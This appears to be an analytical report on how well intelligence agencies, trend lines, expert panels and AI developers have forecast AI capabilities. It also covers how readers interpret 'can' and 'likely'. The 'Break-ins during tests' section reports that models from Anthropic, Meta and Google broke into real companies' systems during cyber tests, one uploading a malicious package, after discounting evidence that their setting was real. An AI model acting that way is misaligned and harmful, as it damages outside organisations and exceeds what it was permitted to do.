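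News outlets then turned the warning into different forecasts. CyberScoop's *Intel agencies* reported that the agencies expected hacking abilities like those of Anthropic's Fable 5 to become broadly available to the public within the year, but the agencies had written nothing about public availability. The Decoder's *Five Eyes intelligence alliance says frontier AI models could reshape offensive cyber*, citing the Guardian, reported that the agencies had warned that models able to take down governments and businesses were only months away. Computer Weekly reported that attackers could be using powerful AI within months, although the agencies had written that adversaries were already using AI.

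Andrew Garbarino, the Republican chair of the House Homeland Security Committee, told CyberScoop that the warning underscored what his committee had repeatedly heard, that China was months or perhaps weeks away from matching American frontier AI. The warning itself does not mention China. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released the following month, was still far behind the leading US models at attacking software, so "weeks" was too soon, at least for this kind of work. CyberScoop's own version could still prove correct. It put open-source models about six to eight months behind the leading companies, and "within the year" could mean as late as June 2027.

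### Break-ins during tests

Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The company explained in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that the models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. One model, Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in these four cases, but that finding does not cover a separate case that UK government testers reported.

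Meta confirmed a similar incident, which CNN reported in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026). Google confirmed that its Gemini model had also got into real companies' systems, and *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (The Indian Express, 2026) reports that there were three.

These incidents are strong evidence of what the models can do, because models from three developers got into real systems. The incidents set a lower bound on the models' abilities, since an attacker who chose the targets and directed the work might achieve more.

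The incidents are weaker evidence for the June warning. The Five Eyes cyber security agencies were worried about malicious actors, and no malicious actors took part in these tests. A criminal would need access to the model and would have to get past its safeguards, whereas a model that believes it is in a simulation may attempt things it would otherwise refuse. The incidents are also little evidence of whether AI has transformed attack and defence in general. The dates given are those of the disclosures, so it is uncertain when the incidents happened. If some of the break-ins happened before 22 June, the ability already existed when the agencies wrote that the timeline was months.

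The prediction that models would exceed industry expectations is also hard to check. METR's finding that Anthropic's models have improved about twice as fast since October 2025 is consistent with it, but the agencies did not say what the industry expected in June.

The incidents matter more for the NCSC judgement on automation. If the models chose and carried out each step themselves, those intrusions did not need skilled people in the loop, and the agency's firmer claim, that such people would still be needed, was wrong by 2026. Its other claim, that fully automated advanced attacks were unlikely, may still be right. The agency did not define "advanced", and it was writing about attackers, not developers' tests. Even if the incidents count, it had given such attacks roughly a three in ten chance, and events with those odds happen fairly often.

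None of the three documents estimates how likely a model was to break into a company without anyone intending it. The U.S. Intelligence Community assessment comes closest. It says that humans must keep control of AI and that uses in defence and intelligence need careful engineering to reduce the risks of AI autonomy, but it does not estimate those risks.

### Scenarios without odds

*Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) was written for the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. It describes four possible futures, in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. Hobbs and colleagues considered all four plausible but gave no probabilities because they thought the uncertainty was too great.

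They based the scenarios on published research and interviews with nine experts, and used extrapolations of time horizons to make them more concrete. For software tasks, they reported that GPT-5 could complete work that takes a person 26 minutes with an 80% success rate, and that this length had been doubling every seven months. Each scenario changes the doubling rule. Starting from GPT-5's release in August 2025, the rules give:

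| Scenario | Doubling rule | Task length in mid-2030, at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | One more doubling, then none | About 50 minutes |
| Progress slows | Each doubling takes 30% longer than the last | About 12 hours |
| Progress continues | Every seven months | About 150 hours, or nearly a month of full-time work |
| Progress accelerates | Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | More than a month |

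In the last scenario, the doubling times never add up to more than 7 ÷ (1 − 0.9), or 70 months, however many doublings there are. The projected task length would therefore become infinite in mid-2031. Forethought's model of AI research behaves the same way when returns are high. Hobbs and colleagues avoid the problem by stopping their projections at one month, beyond which they think task length is no longer a useful measure. They admit that the 10% speed-up per doubling is fairly arbitrary. If doublings sped up by 30% each time, the scenario would arrive in 2027, and with 3% it could take until 2034.

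Hobbs and colleagues also describe a variant in which AI goes on to become superintelligent, so the fastest scenario is not an upper bound. They don't label any scenario as the likely one, but they come close by reporting that what experts expected by 2030 matched the two middle scenarios. The experts had little confidence in their predictions and thought a much wider range was plausible. Their calibration can't be measured because the predictions don't include odds.

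The paper uses information up to October 2025 and describes a stall in which capabilities stay at about their level at that time. That stall has not happened, but progress could still stall at a higher level. The paper notes that AI might advance rapidly until 2027 and then plateau.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, uses the same four scenarios, according to the law firm Trowers & Hamlins. In a passage quoted by Computer Weekly, the report says that progress "could plateau near current capability levels, slow, remain steady, or accelerate dramatically". The passage applies "could" to all four outcomes without indicating which is more likely.

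The British government's *AI Scenarios 2030* describes five scenarios, grouped by whether AI progress slows, continues or takes off. It treats adoption, including how much autonomy people will give AI, as a separate uncertainty from capabilities. This helps distinguish what models could do from what people will do with them, even without probabilities for each scenario.

### What agencies can learn

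None of the three agency documents gives an upper-bound or likely estimate for a named developer, though other agency publications may contain one. The closest official example in the earlier cases is the US Commerce Department's upper bound on Huawei's chip output, but it concerns Huawei as a chipmaker, not as an AI developer.

American intelligence agencies have a practical reason to avoid such estimates for most of the leading developers, which are American. The agencies' job is to watch foreign powers, and the law limits what they can collect on American companies. They could still publish estimates for Chinese developers such as DeepSeek or Moonshot, much as they did for North Korea's missile programme in 1999. Secret sources could be especially useful for this, because they might reveal smuggled chips and hidden training runs that outsiders can only guess at.

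Agencies can sometimes get access to American developers' models by agreement. The Decoder reported that US intelligence agencies had early access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and that Anthropic employees were working with the NSA. Early access lets an agency learn what a model can do before release and test it against attack methods and defences that the agency could not show to an outside researcher.

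Early access to a model helps agencies most in estimating what is possible. To estimate what is likely, they also need to know who wants to use such a model, whether those people can get it and what they plan to attack. Agencies have their greatest advantage over developers and independent testers in learning these things, because they can intercept communications, recruit informants and investigate breaches that victims have kept quiet.

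But secret or private evidence can be less alarming than the response to it suggests. According to CyberScoop, the Trump administration restricted Fable 5 because of a threat intelligence report from Amazon, yet older Claude models and open-source Chinese ones could already do what the report described. CyberScoop also noted that the agencies did not specifically cite classified sources for their June warning. They may have seen something worrying in an unreleased model, but American agencies also had secret evidence in 1960, when they badly overestimated the Soviet missile force.

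## How trend lines and expert panels have scored on AI

The intelligence agencies have rarely put odds on what AI developers will achieve. Other forecasters have, either by extending a trend line or by asking a panel of experts, and the dates in some of their forecasts have passed. Most of these forecasts are estimates of what developers are likely to do.

### METR's time horizon trend

To get a trend, METR takes the models that had the longest time horizon at their release, plots the logarithm of each horizon against the release date and fits a straight line. A straight line on that scale means a constant doubling time, d:

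horizon after t days = starting horizon × 2^(t/d)

Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, found that the length of task models could complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person, had doubled about every seven months for models released since 2019. This 50% horizon was just under an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then the best model. They projected that within five years models would be able to do many software tasks that take a person a month. They also tried fitting linear growth and a hyperbola that rises to infinity, but both matched the data less well. METR rejected a curve that levels off because growth had not slowed, so the ceiling could not be estimated from the data.

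Horizons might have been doubling every three to five months since 2024, but METR based that estimate on only six models. The table starts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon of 56 minutes in February 2025 and projects it forward twice, once with METR's long-run doubling time of 196 days and once with a doubling time of three months.

| Model | Released | Doubling every 196 days | Doubling every three months | METR's estimate |
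|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 1.7 hours | 3.2 hours | 2.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 2.5 hours | 7.4 hours | 4.8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 3.2 hours | 13 hours | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 3.9 hours | 20 hours | At least 16 hours |

The slower line looked reasonable for most of 2025. In November METR measured the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 2 hours 42 minutes and called it on-trend. Opus 4.5, released the same month, had almost twice the horizon the line implied, and by April 2026 the line was too low by a factor of four. The measurements are noisy, but the gap is too large for noise to explain. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 as 5 to 66 hours, and even 5 hours is well above the trend.

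Some forecasters instead overestimated the pace of progress. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, had thought there were fairly good arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which might have meant an eight-hour horizon by August. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) acknowledged that this had not happened. GPT-5's horizon was little more than two hours. The first model in the table to pass eight hours was Opus 4.6, six months later.

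In January, METR (2026) also expanded its test from 170 tasks to 228. Its estimate of the doubling time fell from 165 days to 131 for the trend since 2023, and from 109 days to 89 for the trend since 2024. Part of the steeper trend came from the new tasks, which raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%, to 3.6 hours, and lowered that of one GPT-4 version by 57%. METR corrected a statistical error in March, and in April Lee estimated GPT-5's horizon at three hours. A forecast that GPT-5 would exceed three hours would therefore have been wrong by the August estimate, right by the January one and too close to call by the April one.

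Then the test ran out of hard tasks. Only 31 of the 228 take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those. It now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. *30 Months on the Exponential (in Charts)* (One Useful Thing, 2026) puts the last usable figure at 17 hours. In November, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that improvement was still rapid but getting harder to measure. The trend has therefore had no reliable test since the spring.

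Two reanalyses suggest that the growth rate is more robust than the individual horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people take and for their failed attempts. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But counting the failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a consistent error in the human times could raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3.

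Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, questioned whether all doublings of the time horizon are equally hard. Tasks that take a person two minutes were almost as difficult for AI as tasks that take 30, so a model could cross that range with a modest gain in ability. Going from 30 minutes to five hours was much harder than going from three minutes to 30, although both are tenfold increases. The best models crossed the easy range between GPT-4 in 2023 and o1 at the end of 2024, so their fast growth since then is more impressive than the same growth would have been earlier.

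### Benchmark tasks and real ones

The original trend underestimated progress on METR's tasks, but extrapolations of METR's chart have greatly overestimated progress on the work that AI companies do. Naam found that the overestimate was growing every month.

In October 2026, OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, so their 50% time horizon on that work was probably about three hours. Six months earlier, Mythos Preview had a 50% time horizon of at least 16 hours on METR's tasks. The companies and models differ, but those differences alone can't easily explain a roughly fivefold gap.

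METR had warned about this. Its tasks are tidier than real work, and the people it timed were skilled but new to the project, like freelance contractors. Someone who knows the code would often finish sooner. A 50% horizon also doesn't mean that a model has an even chance on every task of that length. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and was inconsistent on the rest.

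Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the industry, objected to the excitement over Mythos Preview on similar grounds in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*. He argued that a model can fail half its attempts and still get the headline figure, and that the tasks cover only software. He also pointed out that the model was close to trend on a broader measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index.

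### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Most benchmarks are useful for only a year or two. At first every model fails, and soon afterwards the best ones get nearly everything right. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method that Epoch AI's index uses to join many short-lived tests into one long scale. They assume that:

score of model m on benchmark b = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

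Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is how sharply scores rise as capability passes that difficulty, and σ is an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. A computer adjusts every C, D and α until the predicted scores are as close as possible to 1,324 real scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks. This puts two models on the same scale even if they never took the same benchmark, provided that other models' scores link the benchmarks they took.

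The method assumes that one number can describe a model, which is only roughly true. Claude models did better at coding than their overall capability implied, as did Google's Gemini models with images.

Ho and colleagues found that the best models' scores had been rising by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. They extended this trend to October 2028, which gave a score of about 4.4, and converted that score into a time horizon of 17 weeks. Their published formula gives about 1,900 hours for that score, or 48 working weeks of 40 hours, so anyone who reads "17 weeks" as four months in a job will greatly underestimate the forecast.

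The public index uses larger numbers, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so 0.55 units is roughly 13 points. Extending the line from GPT-5 gives about 166 for November 2026, when Epoch AI reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 174. After 15 months, the forecast was about seven months behind. METR's trend of doubling every seven months fell further behind, by about 13 months in a little over 13 months.

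The index's measured growth rate has also changed less. In September 2026 Epoch AI put the rate since September 2024 at about 14 points a year. A broad average of many tests seems easier to extrapolate than the length of software tasks, perhaps because a jump in one skill moves the average less.

However, a model can score highly without being able to do an employee's job well. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch expects of its staff.

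### A forecast that depends on compute

A trend line contains no account of what is driving it. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, tried to supply one. In their model, algorithms improve only as fast as developers add computing power for experiments, and over the long run this leads to a simple rule:

future horizon growth = (past horizon growth ÷ past compute growth) × future compute growth

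If the growth rate of compute halves, the time it takes for the length of tasks AI can complete to double would rise from seven months to 14. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* applies this rule to OpenAI's projections of its compute spending, in which growth slows from about 2028. AI would then complete month-long tasks with 50% success in 2033, rather than in 2029 as the current trend implies. For 80% success, the delay would be seven years.

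Nobody can score those dates yet, but the ratio of horizon growth to compute growth can be checked. OpenAI's compute and horizons had grown at nearly the same rate since 2018, so tripling its compute should roughly triple its horizon. OpenAI's computing capacity did triple in the year from December 2024, but by Lee's figures its best model's horizon grew ninefold, from 40 minutes to about six hours.

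One year of noisy measurements can't refute the model, and its results apply only once growth has become steady. Still, METR also found that faster growth in training compute had not caused the recent acceleration at Anthropic. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledged that their assumption rules out software progress that speeds up further software progress. They showed that larger models in the Llama and Qwen families had longer horizons, in fairly steady proportion to training compute, but this does not test the assumption because the models within each family were built with the same methods.

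### A tournament and a standing panel

In 2022 there was little data for drawing trend lines. That year the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, ran a tournament on threats to humanity. Of the 169 participants, 89 were superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests, and 80 were experts in AI and other fields. They made forecasts, read one another's reasons and revised their forecasts.

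One question was when an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils. The superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that it would happen by 2025, and their median date was 2035. The experts gave an 8.6% chance, and their median date was 2030. In July 2025, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems, enough for gold.

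One event is little evidence about calibration, but the experts had given this one almost four times the probability that the superforecasters had, so it favours the experts by nearly four to one. Across four questions on AI benchmarks, the superforecasters had given an average probability of about 10% to what happened, and the experts about 25%. The same burst of progress in language models led to all four results, though, so they are closely related.

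The participants overestimated progress in some climate technologies, so they were not simply pessimistic about technology. Skill at forecasting elections and wars may not help much in a field that is speeding up, where it is a mistake to follow the usual advice and expect little change from the past.

The institute's current project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, repeatedly surveys the same people. Its early rounds included 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. They were asked which of three scenarios the world would most resemble at the end of 2030. In the fastest, AI outperforms any human software engineer and does years of research in days or weeks. On average, the experts gave this scenario a 23% chance and the slowest 28%, which left about half for the middle one. These forecasts can't be scored until the end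 of 2030, and even then the result will depend partly on how the panel itself judges the state of AI.

Larger surveys have the same problem over a longer period. Sarma and colleagues report that, between surveys a year apart, AI researchers' median forecast for when machines will beat people at every task moved 13 years closer, to 2047. Their median forecast for the full automation of labour moved from 2164 to 2116. Neither forecast can be scored for decades, but a 48-year shift between surveys shows that the forecast was imprecise. Changing the wording of a question can also shift the answers by 10 to 15 years.

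### From 2.5% to 41.3% in 13 months

The Remote Labor Index shows how fast a result can change. In October 2025, Mazeika and colleagues gave AI agents freelance projects that clients had paid for, and counted how often the agents' work was at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

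The S-shaped curve behind Epoch AI's index helps explain why such jumps surprise people. If ability had risen steadily along a curve like that, the score would have been only about 12% halfway through those 13 months. Most of the gain would have come in the second half, without any acceleration in the underlying ability. Ho and colleagues note that forecasting is especially hard before models reach the steep part of the curve. A forecaster who saw a score of 2.5% in October 2025 could not tell how steep that part would be or when models would reach it.

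### Developers' own forecasts

In March 2025 Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, meaning systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most fields and can work on their own for days or weeks. In late 2025 Greenblatt examined this prediction in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* and put the chance of it coming true at about 6%.

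The forecast was too vague to score, so Greenblatt proposed a test. Powerful AI should at least be able to do all or nearly all AI research without people, so the forecast fails if AI clearly can't do this by the start of July 2027. Anthropic had also published no milestones for 2026, so Greenblatt derived some by shortening the *AI 2027* timeline to 60% of its length.

| Date | Speed-up of research engineers | Length of task AI usually completes |
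|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 1.8 times | A day |
| June 2026 | Almost 3 times | Two weeks |
| September 2026 | About 5 times | Many months |
| December 2026 | Full or nearly full automation | All or nearly all research engineering |
| March 2027 | Powerful AI exists | |

OpenAI's figures are far below this path, since even in October its agents completed only about a third of tasks that take a person four to eight hours. The figures don't cover Anthropic's agents, and Anthropic never endorsed the milestones, but it would need an enormous lead over OpenAI to be close to meeting them.

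An earlier prediction by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also overestimated the speed of progress. In early 2025 he expected AI to be writing 90% of code within three to six months, or by September at the latest. Greenblatt believed this had not come true, though that depends on whose code one counts.

If powerful AI does not arrive by the deadline, that will be only weak evidence against Anthropic's forecast. Greenblatt assumed that Anthropic meant a probability of about 50%. On that assumption, Anthropic gave a 50% chance of a miss, while a sceptic who put the probability of arrival at 6% gave a 94% chance, so a miss would favour the sceptic by less than two to one. Arrival on time would favour Anthropic by about eight to one.

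Greenblatt's forecasts have also been too slow. The same article forecast that AI would speed up research engineering around twofold by early 2027. It also extended METR's trend to a 16-hour horizon by the end of 2026, which Mythos Preview reached about eight months early. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and METR's own team did not expect substantial acceleration either. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR's finding that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled changed the minds of some experts who had thought self-improving AI was further off.

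People who expected AI to work alone on long projects by now overestimated its progress, but AI has also done more for the overall pace of research than those who expected little effect had predicted. It can apparently speed up a research company a good deal while still failing most day-long tasks.

### The missing upper bounds

Ho and colleagues gave a 95% range of 2.6 to 30 weeks around their 17-week forecast, but the top of that range reflects uncertainty about the trend, not the most that developers could achieve. None of these forecasters published an upper bound based on known constraints. For the time horizons measured so far, the closest substitute is the three-month doubling time, which gives a horizon of 20 hours for April 2026. If METR had published that as an upper bound in March 2025, Mythos Preview's horizon would have fallen within it, though partly by luck. The three-month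 rate was the fast end of a guess based on six models, and no known constraint prevented faster growth. After METR changed its tasks, GPT-5's revised horizon was slightly above the three-month trend line.

A real upper bound has to start from inputs such as computing power, and no one has a dependable way to predict capabilities from them. Whitfill and colleagues derived one of the few rules that try to. Applied to OpenAI at the end of 2024, with compute tripling in a year, their rule would have capped the time horizon at about two hours, but the company reached six.

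Forecasters in the tournament estimated how likely an AI was to win the mathematics gold medal and when it would happen, not what the best-funded developer could do by 2025 if it made the contest a priority. In 2022 no known constraint ruled out a gold medal, so the answer to that second question would have had to be that a developer could win one. That answer would have allowed for the surprise, but also for almost any other result. Asking what a developer could score on the Remote Labor Index has the same weakness, because the only certain limit on the score was 100%.

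Anthropic's forecast would have been more defensible as a statement of what was possible. Greenblatt noticed that the company wrote "we expect" in some statements and used words like "could" in others. If Greenblatt's numbers are right, powerful AI by early 2027 was likely enough to prepare for. Greenblatt called even a 6% chance very concerning, but "we expect" implied a chance about eight times as high.

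## Whether separate estimates help readers and decision makers

Publishing an estimate of what a developer could do alongside an estimate of what it will probably do helps only if readers can tell the two apart. In studies that mostly asked about batteries, clothes and the climate, psychologists have found that people often take "could" to imply a much higher probability than the speaker had reason to give.

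### What people hear in "can"

Much of this research is by Karl Halvor Teigen, a psychologist at the University of Oslo, and his co-authors. In four experiments, Teigen and Filkuková (2013), in *Can > Will*, showed people how much a product varied and asked them to complete natural sentences about it with "will" or "can". For a laptop battery that lasted between 1.5 and 3.5 hours, people typically wrote that it *will* last 1.5 or 2.5 hours but *can* last 3.5. They often added "at least" or "about" to statements with "will", and "up to" to statements with "can". So in everyday speech, people already use "can" somewhat like an upper bound.

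In a fifth experiment, listeners understood "can" to mean possible, but they also took the outcomes it described to be probable. Yet in experiments of this kind, only 5% to 10% of the batteries lasted the full 3.5 hours, according to Teigen's (2022) review, *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*.

Juanchich, Teigen and Gourdon (2013) measured the gap between what speakers mean by "possible" and what listeners understand in *Top scores are possible, bottom scores are certain*. They gave 50 people charts for batteries, a diet and shrinking jeans, and between 73% and 77% used the highest value to complete a sentence beginning "it is possible". They also asked 43 Norwegian students what a speaker means by "It is possible that the laptop battery will last 3 hours", and the average answer was a 52.6% chance. A speaker who calls an outcome with a 5% to 10% chance "possible" can therefore lead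 a listener to overestimate its probability by a factor of five to ten.

Those were two separate groups, but the same people can make both judgements. In Juanchich and Sirota's *How much will the sea level rise?*, participants called a 45 cm rise "possible" when 10% of the projections showed it, then put its chance at 50%. Across four experiments, 59% of verbal predictions were of extreme rises, and people's beliefs about climate change did not explain who made them. *It can become 5 °C warmer* (Teigen, Filkukova and Hohle, 2018) found the same pattern with "can", "could", "may" and "possible", in both Norwegian and English.

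The effect has limits. In *People prefer to predict middle, most likely quantitative outcomes* (Juanchich, Sirota and Teigen, 2023), 114 British participants chose both the probability phrase and the value. Only 15% of their statements were about extreme values. Most people predicted the middle of the range, though they still overestimated its probability. Words like "can" and "possible" seem to lead speakers to choose extreme values, so a writer who avoids those words may partly avoid the effect.

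None of these experiments, including those about battery life, involved an actor who first had to decide whether to try. Someone who reads that Iran could test a missile has to consider whether Iran would choose to, as well as whether its engineering is good enough, and might discount the statement either more or less than the battery studies suggest.

The subject matter probably also affects how people interpret a statement. Filkukova and Teigen, in *Interpretations of "can" and "will" in Consumer Communication About Risks and Benefits*, found that people thought side effects that "can" happen were more frequent than a product's intended benefits. If the same applies to forecasts, people may overestimate the chance of a danger more than the chance of a benefit.

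"Likely" can also mislead readers when it describes a quantity. Teigen's 2025 award lecture, *EADM Lifetime Contribution Award, SPUDM 2025*, described a study in which people saw a chart of possible highway costs. Costs of $100 million to $110 million, in the middle of the distribution, had a 16% chance, and 79% of people called that range likely. Few said the same about the high or low end of the chart, although each also had a 16% chance. People apparently used "likely" to mean typical. Readers told that a developer will likely train a model with 2.6e26 FLOP may therefore learn which figure is most typical, but not the odds of anything close to it.

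An obvious fix is to add a second phrase, as in "could, but is very unlikely to", but the word "unlikely" can make experts seem to agree less. *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* (Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues, 2025) reports eight experiments with 4,150 people, who thought scientists agreed less when an outcome was called "unlikely" than when it was described with an equivalent phrase such as "a small probability". The choice of phrase can also change what people recommend. Teigen's review describes a study in which nearly all participants recommended a migraine treatment that had "some possibility" of helping, but only a third did when its benefit was "quite uncertain". People took both phrases to mean a chance of 30% to 35%.

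### Realistic forecasts that resemble the best case

Assessors can also fail to keep the two estimates separate when making them. In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (1994), Buehler, Griffin and Ross asked students who were finishing their theses when they would submit them. On average, the students predicted 34 days, with 27 if everything went as well as it possibly could and 49 if everything went as badly as it could. Their realistic forecast was closer to the best case than to the worst, but they took 56 days, a week longer than the worst case.

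In a follow-up study, *People Focus on Optimistic Scenarios and Disregard Pessimistic Scenarios While Predicting Task Completion Times* (2000), Newby-Clark, Ross and colleagues found that people's realistic scenarios resembled their best-case ones, and that imagining a pessimistic scenario had little effect on when people predicted they would finish.

Asking people for more confidence doesn't necessarily make them give wider ranges. Teigen's review reports that software developers gave equally wide ranges for how long their work would take whether researchers asked for 50%, 75% or 90% confidence. Similarly, an assessor who derives both an upper bound and a likely estimate from the same plan may end up with nearly the same answer for each. Calculating the upper bound from inputs and the likely estimate from how long comparable projects took is safer. The US missile analysts of 1999 were more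 exposed to this error because they started from the fastest schedule and added delays.

These studies tested people's predictions about their own work. Buehler and colleagues found that outside observers were more pessimistic, so the bias should be weaker when an analyst assesses a foreign government or a rival company. The findings apply better to developers' own forecasts, such as Amodei's expectation that AI would write 90% of code within months.

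### When it pays to prepare

Suppose that preparing for a danger costs 10 and being caught unprepared costs 1,000. If preparation prevents the whole loss, it is worthwhile whenever the chance of the danger is above 10 ÷ 1,000, or 1%. The danger arises only if some actor tries to cause it and succeeds. An assessor has estimated that an attempt would have a 30% chance of success.

| Chance of an attempt | Chance of success if attempted | Overall chance | Average loss if unprepared | Prepare? |
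|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30% | 3% | 30 | Yes |
| 3.3% | 30% | 1% | 10 | Break-even |
| 2% | 30% | 0.6% | 6 | No |
| 10% | 0%, because the danger lies above the upper bound | 0% | 0 | No |

The actor's capability is the same in the first three rows, so the decision maker can't choose based on an assessment of capability alone. But if the chance of success is known to be 30%, the decision maker only has to judge whether the chance of an attempt is above about one in thirty. A reader who took "could" to mean a 50% chance would prepare in every row and would be willing to pay up to 500 to do so.

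The last row shows that an upper bound can be enough to rule out a danger. The invented developer in the first worked example could train a model with at most 1.7e27 FLOP. If a danger would need a run of 1e28 FLOP, its chance is zero whatever the developer wants. This conclusion is only as reliable as the bound. A limit on FLOP also rules out a large run more safely than it rules out what such a run would achieve, because a developer may achieve the same with less compute, as DeepSeek's efficient models showed.

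Upper bounds also help a decision maker choose when to prepare. Suppose an attempt would be visible as soon as it began, and even the fastest possible programme would take longer than preparing. The decision maker could then wait and pay 10 only if an attempt started. With a 10% chance of an attempt, waiting would cost 1 on average instead of 10. But if the fastest programme would take two years and preparing takes three, waiting is dangerous because the programme could finish a year before the preparations.

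Real preparations rarely prevent the whole loss. If they prevent half of it, the break-even chance doubles to 2%. Preparations can also provoke a response that makes them less effective. In 1999 the National Intelligence Council expected countries developing missiles to respond to American missile defences with larger forces and countermeasures.

### Four ways to plan

People who favour planning around capabilities point out that a leader can change plans in a day, while a defence takes years to build. Capabilities are also easier to observe than intentions, which analysts have misjudged badly. In a September 1962 estimate, US analysts judged that the Soviet Union would probably not put offensive missiles in Cuba. By Smith's account, they thought that doing so would be out of keeping with past Soviet conduct and would probably end in disaster, but the missiles were already on their way. A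 government that had planned for what the Soviet Union could do would have been better prepared.

Smith suggested that the estimators had probably meant that the deployment was unlikely but so grave that the government should prepare for it anyway. This reasoning, shown in the first row of the table, supports preparing for some unlikely dangers, but it depends on having some idea of the odds. Even planners who say they ignore intentions use them to decide whose capabilities to worry about. Otherwise, the United States would have had to plan for Japanese missiles.

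The case for planning on the likely course is that a government can't afford to prepare for everything possible. Suppose it faces 100 separate dangers, each with the costs in the example, and only five have more than a 1% chance of occurring. Preparing for all 100 would cost 1,000. If the other 95 have a 0.1% chance each, 950 of that would go toward preventing an average loss of 95. Upper bounds make this waste more tempting because almost every danger looks serious when an assessor imagines an actor devoting all its resources to it.

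But a planner who prepares only for the most likely outcome will also make expensive mistakes. At 3%, by far the most likely outcome is that nothing happens, yet preparing is worth three times its cost. Expectations about the likely course can also be wrong for years, as when American officials kept underestimating Soviet missile forces in the 1960s. Climate planners face a similar problem, though without hostile intentions, because an average can hide outcomes worth preparing for. Nature Asia's *Extreme global climate outcomes possible under moderate warming* (2026) reported a study finding that drought, fire weather and heavy rain at 2 °C of warming could exceed the average projections for 3 °C or 4 °C.

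Publishing both estimates lets people with different jobs use the one they need. An engineer designing a defence has to know how capable an attacker might become, while an official dividing a budget needs to know how likely that is. Smith gives the example of an October 1954 estimate by US agencies that the USSR could have an ICBM ready for series production in about 1963, or in 1960 at the earliest. The SS-6 entered service in 1960, three years before a reader given only the later date would have expected it.

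Readers given two estimates may remember only one, as happened with the "could" dates in the 1999 missile estimate. Giving two estimates can also protect the writers from criticism, because they can point to whichever one turned out to be more accurate.

Supporters of a single probability distribution argue that it contains what the decision requires. The break-even rule uses the overall 3% and doesn't use the 30% separately. A distribution can also include the chance that the upper bound is wrong. Weather forecasters already work this way to some extent. NOAA, the US weather and ocean agency, endorses the principle that no forecast is complete without a description of its uncertainty, and tries to quantify that uncertainty for emergency managers (NOAA, 2021).

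A single figure leaves out information that matters when circumstances change. An overall risk of 3% could come from a 10% chance that an actor makes an attempt and a 30% chance that it succeeds if it tries, or from 5% and 60%. Today the two cases call for the same preparation. If the actor starts a serious programme tomorrow, the risk rises to 30% in the first case and 60% in the second. The right policy might also differ, since diplomacy mainly affects whether an actor tries and export controls mainly affect whether it succeeds.

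Readers can misunderstand distributions too. *AI 2027*'s most likely year was earlier than its authors' median dates, and many people remembered only that year. Teigen's review notes that people often treat every value in a range as equally likely.

Publishing the two separate estimates along with the overall probability seems better than publishing either alone. An assessor can lead with the overall 3%, then show the 10% and 30% estimates behind it. Readers can use the 3% for the immediate decision and the other two estimates to see how to revise that figure.

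### What numbers add

The proposal relies on numbers being better than words. The political scientist Jeffrey Friedman tested this with Baker and other colleagues in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (2018), using 888,328 forecasts from a tournament on world events. They rounded the forecasters' percentages to coarser scales, including one based on the seven phrases that US intelligence analysts use, then compared the accuracy of the rounded and original forecasts. Rounding consistently made the forecasts less accurate, and the best forecasters lost the most accuracy.

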